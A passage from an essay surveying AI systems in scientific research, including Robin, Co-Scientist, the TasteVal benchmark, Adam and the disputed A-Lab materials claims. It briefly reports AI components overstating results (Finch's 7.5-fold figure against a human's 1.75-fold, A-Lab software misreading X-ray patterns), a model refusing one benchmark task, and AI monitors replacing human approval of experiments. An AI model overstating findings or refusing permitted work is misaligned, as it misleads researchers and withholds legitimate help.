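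This is a good objection to a system that reports the majority view, but a weaker one against a system that can propose hypotheses it considers improbable. Such a system could have given powered flight a 5% chance and listed the problems that had to be solved first. The Wrights built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wings, so part of what they knew and the experts didn't came from new data. A harder question is who would have worked for years on an idea with a 5% chance, since a system that only makes statements cannot commit itself to a project.

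The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports a related argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy accepts that language models can reason from rules, find patterns and choose the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient, but he thinks they cannot invent an explanation that nobody yet has the words for. He argues that a model learns by reducing its errors, and that Newton's theory of gravity left almost none to reduce. To explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, a model would have proposed the planet Vulcan, as astronomers did. Einstein imagined a person in free fall who does not feel their own weight, and Zahavy suggests that this insight depended on physical experience.

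Zahavy may be right about bodies, but he understates what was on record. By 1915 astronomers had searched for Vulcan for decades without success. Physicists could also see that Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, conflicted with special relativity, which implies that no influence can travel faster than light. A system could have found this conflict just by comparing the two theories.

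Zahavy hopes that AI agents could learn to make such leaps by experimenting in simulated worlds, for instance by cutting the cable of a simulated lift. That might help them form new ideas, but a simulation contains only the physics that its designers built in or that it learned from its training data. A simulation trained on ordinary video would show no sign of general relativity, for the same reason that three frames of a falling apple don't.

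None of these cases refutes the strictest version of Zahavy's claim. Swanson combined published findings, AlphaFold predicts proteins' shapes without explaining why they fold that way, and Kosmos relied on an "eat-me" signal that biologists already knew about. But the cases are strong evidence against the broader claim that systems trained on past records can find nothing new. Kosmos proposed an explanation that had not occurred to the experts who owned the data, and most scientists spend their careers on explanations of similar scope. A fairer test of the strict claim would be to train a model only on texts from before 1905 and see whether it arrives at relativity, though nearly every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed that test.

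### What the records leave out

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that much of what scientists know is never published, so an AI cannot learn it by reading more papers.

Some of this is skill, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people cannot put all of their knowledge into words. An experienced researcher may see that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to explain how. Bisht and colleagues give examples from the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. Unlike someone who has only read the papers, researchers in that field know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, and which impressive measurements reflect the shape of the sample more than the material.

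The other gap is unreported failures. Suppose chemists try a recipe 100 times and it works 20 times. If they publish only the successes, a system that learns from the literature will see 20 attempts that all worked. It might honestly conclude that the recipe is almost certain to work, when the true rate is 20%, and more papers of the same kind would make it more confident in that conclusion.

A 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, which Bisht and colleagues cite, shows how useful the missing failures can be. The researchers trained a machine learning model on attempts to make crystals, including unpublished failures. They then used it to choose conditions for making new compounds called vanadium selenites, and its choices worked better than those of experienced chemists. Published records are a poor guide to what fails, but the model ran no experiments itself, so an assertion-only system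 could do much better if laboratories shared their failures.

Sharing skill is harder. AlphaFold could do without much of this skill because laboratory workers had already used theirs to produce the archived structures, which are in a standard form. Kosmos depends on people more directly. Mitchener and colleagues found that it gave the best insights when they had carefully labelled and adjusted the data first. In some early runs, its results varied with how they had done this. Before one run on Alzheimer's disease, people had checked the quality of the samples and ordered them from the least diseased neurons to the most.

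## Robin and Co-Scientist: AI proposes and people experiment

Kosmos worked with data that people had already collected. Two other AI systems, Robin and Co-Scientist, also propose new experiments, which people then carry out. This is close to the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues planned for Scientist AI, because it produces new measurements although the AI does no laboratory work. *Nature* published papers on both systems in May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams say a scientist would always be involved.

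### From the name of a disease to a drug

Robin comes from the research organisation FutureHouse. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe using it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

People chose the disease and gave its name to Robin. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten processes that might cause the disease, with a laboratory test for each. It ranked the processes and chose one that involves the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells swallow the worn-out tips that light-sensing cells shed, but they do it less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for a drug that would make them swallow more.

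It then reviewed about 400 papers and suggested 30 existing drugs. To rank these, a language model compared them two at a time and judged which had the stronger scientific case. There are 435 possible pairs, of which Robin used 300 at random. A statistical model turned the wins and losses into a strength, s, for each drug, on the assumption that

P(drug A beats drug B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

A drug with three times the strength of another should therefore win three comparisons out of four. This method favours drugs that look likely to work, rather than tests that would provide a lot of information. The ranking also drew on human judgement, because FutureHouse based the language model's instructions on choices experts had made between pairs of drugs. About seven of the model's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten.

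The researchers tested the top five candidates on a laboratory line of retinal pigment cells. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because those were available. The beads glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. The researchers exposed cells to each drug for an hour, added the beads for another three hours, and then measured how brightly individual cells glowed.

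The researchers uploaded the readings and told Robin what kind of analysis they wanted. Finch, the part of Robin that analyses data, wrote code to exclude debris and dead cells and to compare each drug with a control. It found that Y-27632 made the cells swallow more. This compound blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin suggested checking which genes the compound turned up or down, and the researchers did so. Finch found that a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells had become three times as active.

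Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which also blocks ROCK. Japan had approved it for glaucoma in 2014, according to *The Application of Rho Kinase Inhibitors in the Management of Glaucoma*.

How well ripasudil worked is less clear. Finch reported a 7.5-fold increase in swallowing, but a person who analysed the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The person also removed a background signal, which is the only difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe. They call that signal minimal, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Anyone enforcing a rule of truthfulness would have had to decide which figure was right. It is also uncertain whether ripasudil worked better than Y-27632, because the researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would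 require more doses.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), now includes an update on the *Nature* version. The update mentions further tests in human retinal cells and a second candidate, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Neither drug has been shown to help patients with dry macular degeneration, and both would need further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

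### What was already in the literature

Robin's idea was new in a fairly narrow sense. Earlier researchers had suggested drugs that block ROCK for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on swallowing. Robin's search had found a paper reporting that Y-27632 improves swallowing in retinal pigment cells that do it poorly.

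Other researchers had also come close. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had screened for compounds that make retinal pigment cells swallow more. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had tested ripasudil itself on these cells and linked inflammation in them to macular degeneration. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* selected ripasudil in a separate drug screen because it suppresses a change in these cells that leads to scarring.

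So researchers had studied the drug, the cells and the effect, but apparently nobody had combined all three for this disease. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis was a similar combination. Robin had instructions to propose drugs that were novel but had strong evidence behind them, and the easiest way to do both is to propose a small extension of published work.

The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some people called the idea obvious in retrospect. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, replied that this meant they believed it. His team accepts that the discovery is not yet a "move-37" moment, named after a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

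### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

Google's Co-Scientist uses several copies of the language model Gemini to propose, criticise, rank and combine hypotheses. The copies hold simulated debates in a tournament, and a scientist reviews the result (Google DeepMind, *Co-Scientist*, 2026).

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers restricted Co-Scientist to a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates for this leukaemia to test on cells. Three inhibited leukaemia cells and two had little or no effect. One of the successful drugs, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients, so its effect on cells was not very surprising.

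The researchers then set the system a harder task by asking for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory, and giving it no expert feedback. Experts chose three of its candidates, and only one, KIRA6, looked promising. Other researchers had explored KIRA6's target in this cancer, but with different drugs. The table gives the concentration of KIRA6 that inhibited each type of cell by half, so a lower figure means a stronger effect.

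| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells. But the control cells were more sensitive than two of the four leukaemia lines, so a dose high enough to treat those leukaemias might do more harm to other cells. The other two candidates had little effect on MOLM-13 cells, but KIRA6 was also least effective on those cells, and the researchers might well have dropped it if they had tested it only on them. They had chosen the cell lines based partly on Co-Scientist's reasoning and partly on a clinician's advice.

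Co-Scientist later received clinical information along with laboratory results, and suggested that binimetinib might benefit frail patients who had already had many treatments. Its reason was that the body clears the drug in a way that avoids interactions with common antifungal medicines. This is useful, but the patients in the disappointing trial had also had many treatments.

In another project, the experiments came first. Researchers had discovered, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA carrying antibiotic resistance genes spread to new species of bacteria by using tails from different viruses. They gave Co-Scientist minimal background and asked it to explain the spread. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

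This is good evidence that an AI can find the right hypothesis without new data. But people knew it was right only because they had done the experiments, and they had asked a question they already knew had an interesting answer.

Co-Scientist's ranking is a weaker guide when nobody knows the answer. Its hypotheses scored better as it used more computing power on them, but AI scored them. When experts ranked its proposals against those of three other AI models on 11 problems, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 2.5 would mean no preference. Gottweis and colleagues say larger studies are needed.

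### Designs that people can build but not explain

The physicist Mario Krenn has used computer programs to design experiments for about a decade. Many of these experiments aim to produce entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked more closely than any ordinary common cause would allow. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) write that the programs have found experimental setups that no human physicist could find, and that people have built many of these setups in laboratories.

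These designs differ from Robin's drugs because separate software can calculate from known physics whether they should work. Finding one is therefore more like finding a mathematical proof than guessing which drug will affect a cell. Building the design then tests whether real equipment behaves as the theory predicts.

People may still not understand why a design works. Krenn says it usually takes weeks to find out. In one project, a program produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing ones. After studying them for half a year, his team could confirm the calculations but could not explain the idea behind the designs.

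Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They think it would revolutionise science but leave scientists unsatisfied, because scientists also want to understand. They use a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which people understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. Krenn's group had this in mind when they built Theseus, a program that draws experiments as simple graphs and removes unnecessary parts. The simplified graphs let the physicists see why one design worked and extend it to more complicated cases.

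Krenn and Champion say an artificial scientist would also need some version of curiosity, surprise and interest, and that existing measures capture only part of each. For example, surprise could mean that an observation was improbable or that it greatly changed someone's beliefs. A stranger's winning lottery number is very improbable but changes hardly any beliefs. Interest is even harder to define. Krenn and Champion still can't say what makes an idea interesting, even after more than 100 research group leaders helped rate over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas.

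A machine may not need all of this to contribute to science. Robin found a candidate drug without any apparent curiosity, but people had supplied the question and a reason to care about the answer. Krenn and Champion expect people to keep setting the broad direction of research even if machines can do the rest.

### Testing the choice of experiments separately

When an AI proposes an experiment and a person runs it, a good result may be due to either of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by giving everyone the same assistant to run the experiments. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts.

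The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The Researcher cannot write or run experiment code. The Coder may not suggest ideas or interpret results. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder must report the gap instead of filling it. Two AI monitors check that both agents follow these rules.

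In an example task, the Researcher must choose text in nine languages for training a small language model. In its first experiment, it gives each language an equal share of unfiltered text and asks for the model's error in each language. It can then compare later selections with this one.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who used the same Coder and had the same 40 hours of computing time. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. A model's score is

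Efficiency = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. It refused one of the tasks, so its score comes from seven.

They also checked whether separating the proposing of experiments from the running of them made the work less efficient. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it only proposed experiments and 0.80 when it also ran them. The ratio of the first score to the second was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. The separation caused no detectable loss of efficiency in computing time, though a loss of up to about 30% is still possible.

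This is strong evidence that a system can choose experiments well without performing them. This evidence may not fully apply to laboratory work. A computer can run exactly the experiment the Researcher describes, but Robin's researchers had to replace a material they didn't have, and much laboratory skill is hard to put into words.

The tasks also came with a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks this could be chance. People also chose all the problems, so the benchmark did not test whether an AI can find a question worth asking.

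None of the 540 classified AI solutions contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive than people. The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

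A separate test gives some evidence about how many experiments prediction could replace. Models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gives a baseline average error, and random variation sets a minimum that no predictor could beat. The best models' average error was about halfway between the two. Better reasoning could therefore replace some of these experiments, but at present a person or machine still has to run the rest.

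### Who discovered the effect of ripasudil

Rodriques and colleagues write that people carried out Robin's experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". There is a good case for giving Robin most of the credit. It picked the process to target and proposed the drug, and scientists usually credit the person with the idea more than the person who operates the equipment. Le Verrier, for example, is famous for discovering Neptune, although Galle looked through the telescope.

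But "entirely" is too strong. People chose the disease, changed the test, set the doses and decided when a candidate was good enough to stop searching. Finch relied heavily on experts' instructions to produce reliable analyses. People also found the much smaller effect in the data, which would matter to anyone planning a trial.

In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher objects more broadly that AI models can learn only from human scientists. That fairly describes Robin's first list of drugs, which came from papers. It fits the second list less well, because Robin drew on measurements that nobody had made before it proposed them. People had to make those measurements, but they did not know the results in advance.

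Without Robin, the researchers might never have tested ripasudil on these cells. But Robin alone would have produced only a list of 30 plausible drugs, and nobody would have known which of them worked. The hypothesis was mostly Robin's, but the knowledge that ripasudil has this effect came from both Robin and the researchers.

### Whether choosing an experiment is a form of acting

If people do whatever an AI recommends, its recommendations determine what happens in the laboratory, so an AI that chooses experiments is arguably already acting through those people. TasteVal's Researcher is a good example. It was told to get the highest score it could, and it could cancel experiments in progress. It is an agent in the ordinary sense, even though it ran none of the experiments itself.

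Robin is less clear-cut. The question "Which of these drugs has the strongest case?" has the same answer whether or not anyone tests the drugs. Ghareeb and colleagues first built Robin as an agent that could choose its own steps, but it almost always took the same steps in the same order, so they replaced the agent with a fixed program. Proposing useful experiments may therefore require much less freedom than people expect.

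So choosing an experiment isn't necessarily acting, even if the choice has large effects. It becomes more like acting if the system chooses proposals for the effects they will have, and if people are unlikely to refuse them. Specialists working with Co-Scientist rejected most of its 30 leading candidates for leukaemia. In TasteVal, an AI monitor approved the experiments before another AI ran them, so no person had to approve each one.

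People may have less time to review proposals as laboratories become faster. Clinical Laboratory International reports that both *Nature* papers call for closer links to automated laboratories. Schmidgall and colleagues have since connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor, as described in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026). Co-Scientist used the reactor to design a way to make a material in thin layers.

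## Adam and the A-Lab: machines that run their own experiments

Robin and Co-Scientist left the laboratory work to people, but some machines do it themselves. According to King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990. From then on, a machine could run an experiment it had selected to distinguish between rival hypotheses, instead of relying on someone else's data.

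Two later systems are closed-loop laboratories, in which a machine chooses, runs and interprets experiments and then chooses the next. Ross King's team built Adam, which worked out what some yeast genes do, and its findings have been fairly uncontroversial. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, made dozens of materials in 2023, and chemists disputed what they were for the next two years.

### How Adam matched genes to enzymes

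A yeast cell makes the substances it needs through chains of chemical reactions. Most of these reactions depend on an enzyme, and a gene encodes each enzyme. In the 2000s, biologists still didn't know which genes encoded some of the enzymes yeast seemed to have. They called these "orphan" enzymes.

Adam started with a model of yeast metabolism that people had written in a logic programming language. It covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the substances that metabolic reactions use up or produce. A program could use the model to deduce what yeast should be able to make from a given food and what should change if a gene were missing.

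To find candidate genes for an orphan enzyme, Adam looked up genes that encode the enzyme in other species and searched for yeast genes with similar sequences. Related genes often have different functions, so each candidate was only a hypothesis that the gene encodes the enzyme.

Adam tested these hypotheses on strains of yeast that each lacked one gene. If a gene helps yeast make the amino acid lysine, for example, adding a substance from the lysine pathway should affect the strain without that gene differently from ordinary yeast. If the gene isn't involved, the substance should affect both strains in the same way. Adam used the model to choose which substances to add, and grew both strains with and without them.

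Robot arms took the strains from a freezer, put them into small wells and moved them between incubators and plate readers. Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. It measured the cloudiness of every well at least every half hour. In all, it made about 6.7 million measurements, which formed 26,495 growth curves.

The 2009 results covered 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. For 18 of the 20, the growth curves distinguished the strains better than chance at the usual 5% significance level. King's team then searched the literature and found that six of the 20 already had strong evidence behind them. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. Five of the six had passed Adam's test, but one had not, so the test could miss a true answer.

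Another of the 18 was probably a mistake, with Adam attributing a real effect to the wrong cause. The strain without a gene called *BCY1* grew very differently, and randomly labelled samples would give so clear a result less than 1 time in 10,000. But biologists already knew that this gene makes a protein that restrains a regulatory enzyme, and losing that protein could by itself change the yeast's growth. This left 12 new hypotheses with experimental support.

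The team also checked one group of results by hand. Adam's results pointed to three genes for an enzyme in the lysine pathway whose genes had been a puzzle for about 50 years. The team purified the protein that each gene encodes and mixed it with the enzyme's raw materials, and all three proteins carried out the reaction. One of the three genes was among those already in the literature, so the check directly confirmed two of the 12 new hypotheses.

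People also did much of the other work. According to the University of Cambridge, the biologist Stephen Oliver and his colleague Pınar Pir helped build the model, chose the growth conditions and worked out why biologists had missed these genes. Part of the reason is that yeast often has several genes with overlapping functions, so removing one has only a small effect. A technician refilled Adam's supplies and stayed nearby in case something broke.

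King's team considered the objection that Adam's discoveries were already implicit in what people had given it. They agreed that the new knowledge was modest, but not that it was trivial. A system that only asserts truths could have drawn up the same 20 hypotheses from the same databases, and could probably have planned the growth experiments, but it could not have told which hypotheses the growth curves would support.

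### From testing explanations to searching for drugs

Adam's successor, Eve, looks for drugs. It tests some of the compounds in a collection, learns which chemical features tend to go with success, and uses that to pick the next compounds to test. Nature's *Inside the 'self-driving' lab revolution* (2026) mentions an early result from 2018, when Eve helped to show that triclosan, a common antimicrobial, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need.

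King regards Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. Adam compared explicit explanations and revised the probability of each as results came in. Eve mainly searched for compounds that work, which does not require explaining why they work. Most closed-loop laboratories since then have been more like Eve.

### Hacking's case for intervening

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people have better reason to believe in things they can use than in things that merely appear in a successful theory. His best-known example is an experiment in which physicists changed the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded, "if you can spray them then they are real". Even if physicists one day replace their theory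 of the electron, they will still have something they can spray at the ball to change its charge.

He made a related argument about microscopes. Technicians can draw a grid of labelled squares, shrink it until it is too small to see with the naked eye, and look at it through several kinds of microscope that work on different physical principles. If every microscope shows the same labelled squares, it would be absurd to suppose the instruments created them, because people made the grid and know what is on it.

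Adam's work fits this argument well. Before the experiments, the case for each gene was that its sequence looked right. The experiments added evidence of what happened when the gene was removed. Removing the gene directly changed the thing the hypothesis was about, so it could rule out most confounders.

*BCY1* shows a limit of the argument, since someone can manipulate a thing successfully and still be wrong about how it produces its effect. Hacking could accept this, because he held that experimenters need only a few modest truths about the things they manipulate, not a full understanding of them.

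Hacking's argument also doesn't require the person who believes in a thing to be the one who manipulates it. An assertion-only system that read Adam's records would have nearly as good grounds for its conclusions as Adam had. Skill is a partial exception, because Hacking thought people learn to tell a real structure from an artefact in a microscope largely by handling and altering what they look at.

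### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, in 17 days and 355 experiments.

People chose the targets with the help of a program. They started with compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that a large database listed as only theoretical. They removed any that contained rare, toxic or radioactive elements or would react with air, and kept those whose ingredients were easy to get.

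For each target, the A-Lab proposed up to five recipes, using models trained on published ones. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. If no recipe worked well enough, the A-Lab used its earlier results to devise others. For example, one route to a calcium iron phosphate stalled because the ingredients first formed two compounds that had little tendency to react further. The A-Lab found a route that avoided both, and the yield rose by about 70%.

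Software interpreted each sample's X-ray pattern to decide whether the recipe had worked. Like the dots in Shechtman's diffraction patterns, the peaks in an X-ray pattern mark the angles at which a sample scatters strongly, and they depend on how its atoms are arranged. The software had no measured patterns of the targets, so it relied on patterns simulated from their calculated structures. It had also learned the patterns of known compounds containing the same elements. It ran 100 variants of a neural network on each sample and accepted the answer most of them gave.

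A second program then checked that answer using Rietveld refinement. It started from a model of the proposed crystals and adjusted details such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab stopped looking for a better recipe.

The A-Lab could therefore learn from a failed recipe, but it had no comparable way to discover that it had misread a pattern. If the software wrongly reported a success, the A-Lab moved on to the next target.

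### What the critics found in the X-ray patterns

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media soon after the paper appeared, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full analysis. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab's team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. It concludes that none was new.

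In 36 of the 43, the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample, but 35 of these had at least one of the following problems.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| There is no evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
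| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem was the one with order. Two metals in a crystal may each have their own fixed positions or share the same positions at random. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets assumed fixed positions, because random arrangements are much harder to compute. Many of the targets were therefore ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in a disordered form.

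One target contained three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. If the two metals had been ordered as predicted, the X-ray pattern should have had an extra peak at about 21°, but it had none. The A-Lab's team fitted the pattern with a disordered structure, in which the metals share the same positions.

Leeman and colleagues worked out what the sample probably was from the size of its repeating unit. This is 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å in the corresponding form of nickel oxide, and roughly in proportion for mixtures of the two. In the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203 Å, so the share of nickel was

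(4.214 − 4.203) ÷ (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This is close to the one in four that went into the furnace. The sample was apparently an ordinary mixed oxide of a kind chemists had studied for years.

In other cases the measurements could not have settled the question. One target contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions of the compound have nearly identical patterns. Under Bayes' rule, such a pattern barely changes the odds between the two versions, which already favoured the one that people had made before.

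Leeman and colleagues attributed the errors partly to a habit of looking only for evidence that the target had been made. A good fit to the target is weak evidence if nobody has checked whether known compounds, alone or mixed together, fit equally well. Susan Latturner, an outside chemist, told Chemistry World (2024) that the A-Lab's approach was interesting and worth publishing. But she said that until software can handle atoms that share positions, a knowledgeable person has to work out what a machine has made.

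### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World reports that he agreed a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In January 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, with outside reviewers assessing the result, they upheld 36 of the A-Lab's successes, which are not the same 36 compounds as in the critics' table. They judged four others inconclusive and dropped one target because it had been in the training data by mistake.

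The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel" and is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The paper claims 36 successes out of 57 targets and acknowledges that many of the targets, or close relatives of them, had appeared in earlier experimental reports. It also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

That definition removes much of the disagreement. The critics said that the A-Lab had mostly made known disordered compounds, which can be true of many samples that the corrected paper counts as successes. The two sides differ mainly on whether a disordered product confirms a prediction of an ordered one. The critics seem to have the better argument here, because the predicted order was often the only thing that would have made the compound new.

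The software and the people made different mistakes. The software misjudged or overstated what was in some samples. It only compared patterns and estimated amounts, so it could not judge whether a compound was new to science. People claimed that the compounds were new, relying on databases that turned out to have gaps. Adam's database had gaps too, but King's team searched the literature before publishing and reported that six of Adam's hypotheses were not new.

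By Hacking's standard, the A-Lab also had less control over the property in dispute, which was how atoms are arranged inside a grain of powder. It could change the ingredients and the temperature, and its results are good evidence about which recipes react. But it could not change the arrangement of the atoms separately, and it never used the supposed order to produce a further effect. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes from the dispute that contact with the physical world does not remove the risk of misinterpretation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) now cites the A-Lab as evidence that such a laboratory can work as a system, but not for its count of new materials.

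### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a general form of this difficulty in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars were picking up gravitational waves, ripples in space that general relativity predicts. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. Either Weber's detector was faulty or theirs were not sensitive enough.

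The physicists couldn't tell which detectors were good without knowing whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to know that. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, and that scientists ended the dispute partly by deciding whose work to trust.

The regress does not arise when everyone can recognise success. Collins had also studied people building a type of powerful laser. They knew when one worked, because its beam could vaporise concrete.

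Philosophers such as Allan Franklin replied that scientists can often test an apparatus on something they already understand. Weber's critics sent known electrical pulses into their bars and checked that the detectors registered them. This is a good answer, but it assumes that a real wave would affect the bar much as the pulse does, and Weber could dispute that.

The A-Lab faced a version of the regress. Its reading of a pattern was trustworthy if the software could recognise the target, but nobody had a confirmed sample of the target to test the software on. The software had itself produced the high success rate, so that rate was not evidence that the software was reliable.

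Chemists can partly check the software by preparing mixtures of known powders and seeing whether it identifies the ingredients. *Dara* (2025) describes a newer program for reading X-ray patterns and reports tests on mixtures of starting materials and on the products of simple reactions, with comparisons to other software and to human analysis. The program considers several explanations of each pattern, which addresses the critics' complaint about testing only for confirmation. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that the A-Lab's group now has ambiguous patterns flagged for a human expert.

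Tests on known mixtures would not help with the compound of lead, tin and antimony, because X-rays hardly distinguish its two forms. Telling them apart requires a second instrument that responds to a different property, like the different microscopes that Hacking's observers compared. A machine could do this as well as a person, if its designers gave it the second instrument and a reason to use it.

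### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein mixtures

Language models now run some closed-loop laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* (2026), researchers from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks describe one of the largest trials so far. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. In this method, chemists take the protein-making machinery from broken-up bacteria and add DNA, salts, a source of energy and other ingredients. The yield depends on the exact mixture, and there are too many possible mixtures to try them all.

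GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, and software checked that the equipment could prepare them. Ginkgo's robots then made the mixtures and measured the protein, and GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch. In six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture cut the cost of the protein by about 40% compared with the best earlier result, from $698 to $422 a gram, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

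People set the goal and chose the protein. They prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and helped improve the laboratory procedure. The researchers demonstrated the savings for only one protein, so the same mixture may not be best for others.

The result has not led to a dispute like the one over the A-Lab, probably largely because of the choice of task. The protein glows, so a plate reader can measure how much of it a mixture makes, and the prices of the ingredients are known. As with Collins's laser, everyone could agree beforehand on what would count as success. Claims to have found a new material or the cause of a disease rarely come with such a clear test. The falling cost does not show whether GPT-5 revised its ideas in response to the results or simply benefited from trying so many mixtures.

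The robots did work that would have taken people a very long time, but GPT-5 produced only six sets of designs, and a person could have read and approved each one without delaying the project much. An assertion-only system could in principle have written the designs as recommendations and let people decide whether to pass them to the robots. The saving in labour came mostly from automating the experiments, and much less from letting the model start them without permission.

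In less specialised laboratories, carrying out the experiments can be the obstacle. R&D World reports on AutoLabs, a system in which language-model agents turn a chemist's request into instructions for a robot. The instructions loaded correctly for four of the five test experiments and had occasional problems in the fifth, which used several plates. The robot could fully carry out only two of the five.

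## Tests of whether AI research agents revise their beliefs

GPT-5's protein mixtures could have kept getting cheaper even if the model had never revised its beliefs, but many researchers expect a scientist to revise them. King's definition of an AI scientist includes repeatedly revising hypotheses, and some people who worry about AI safety make the stronger claim that important research requires a system that can reflect on its own reasoning.

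Part of "reflection" is easy to observe, as when a researcher notices that evidence contradicts a hypothesis, drops the hypothesis, and changes the method or the question. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of formal theories of belief change, distinguishes adding a belief from revision, which also removes whatever conflicts with the new belief. Choosing what to remove takes judgement because, as Duhem pointed out, a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong.

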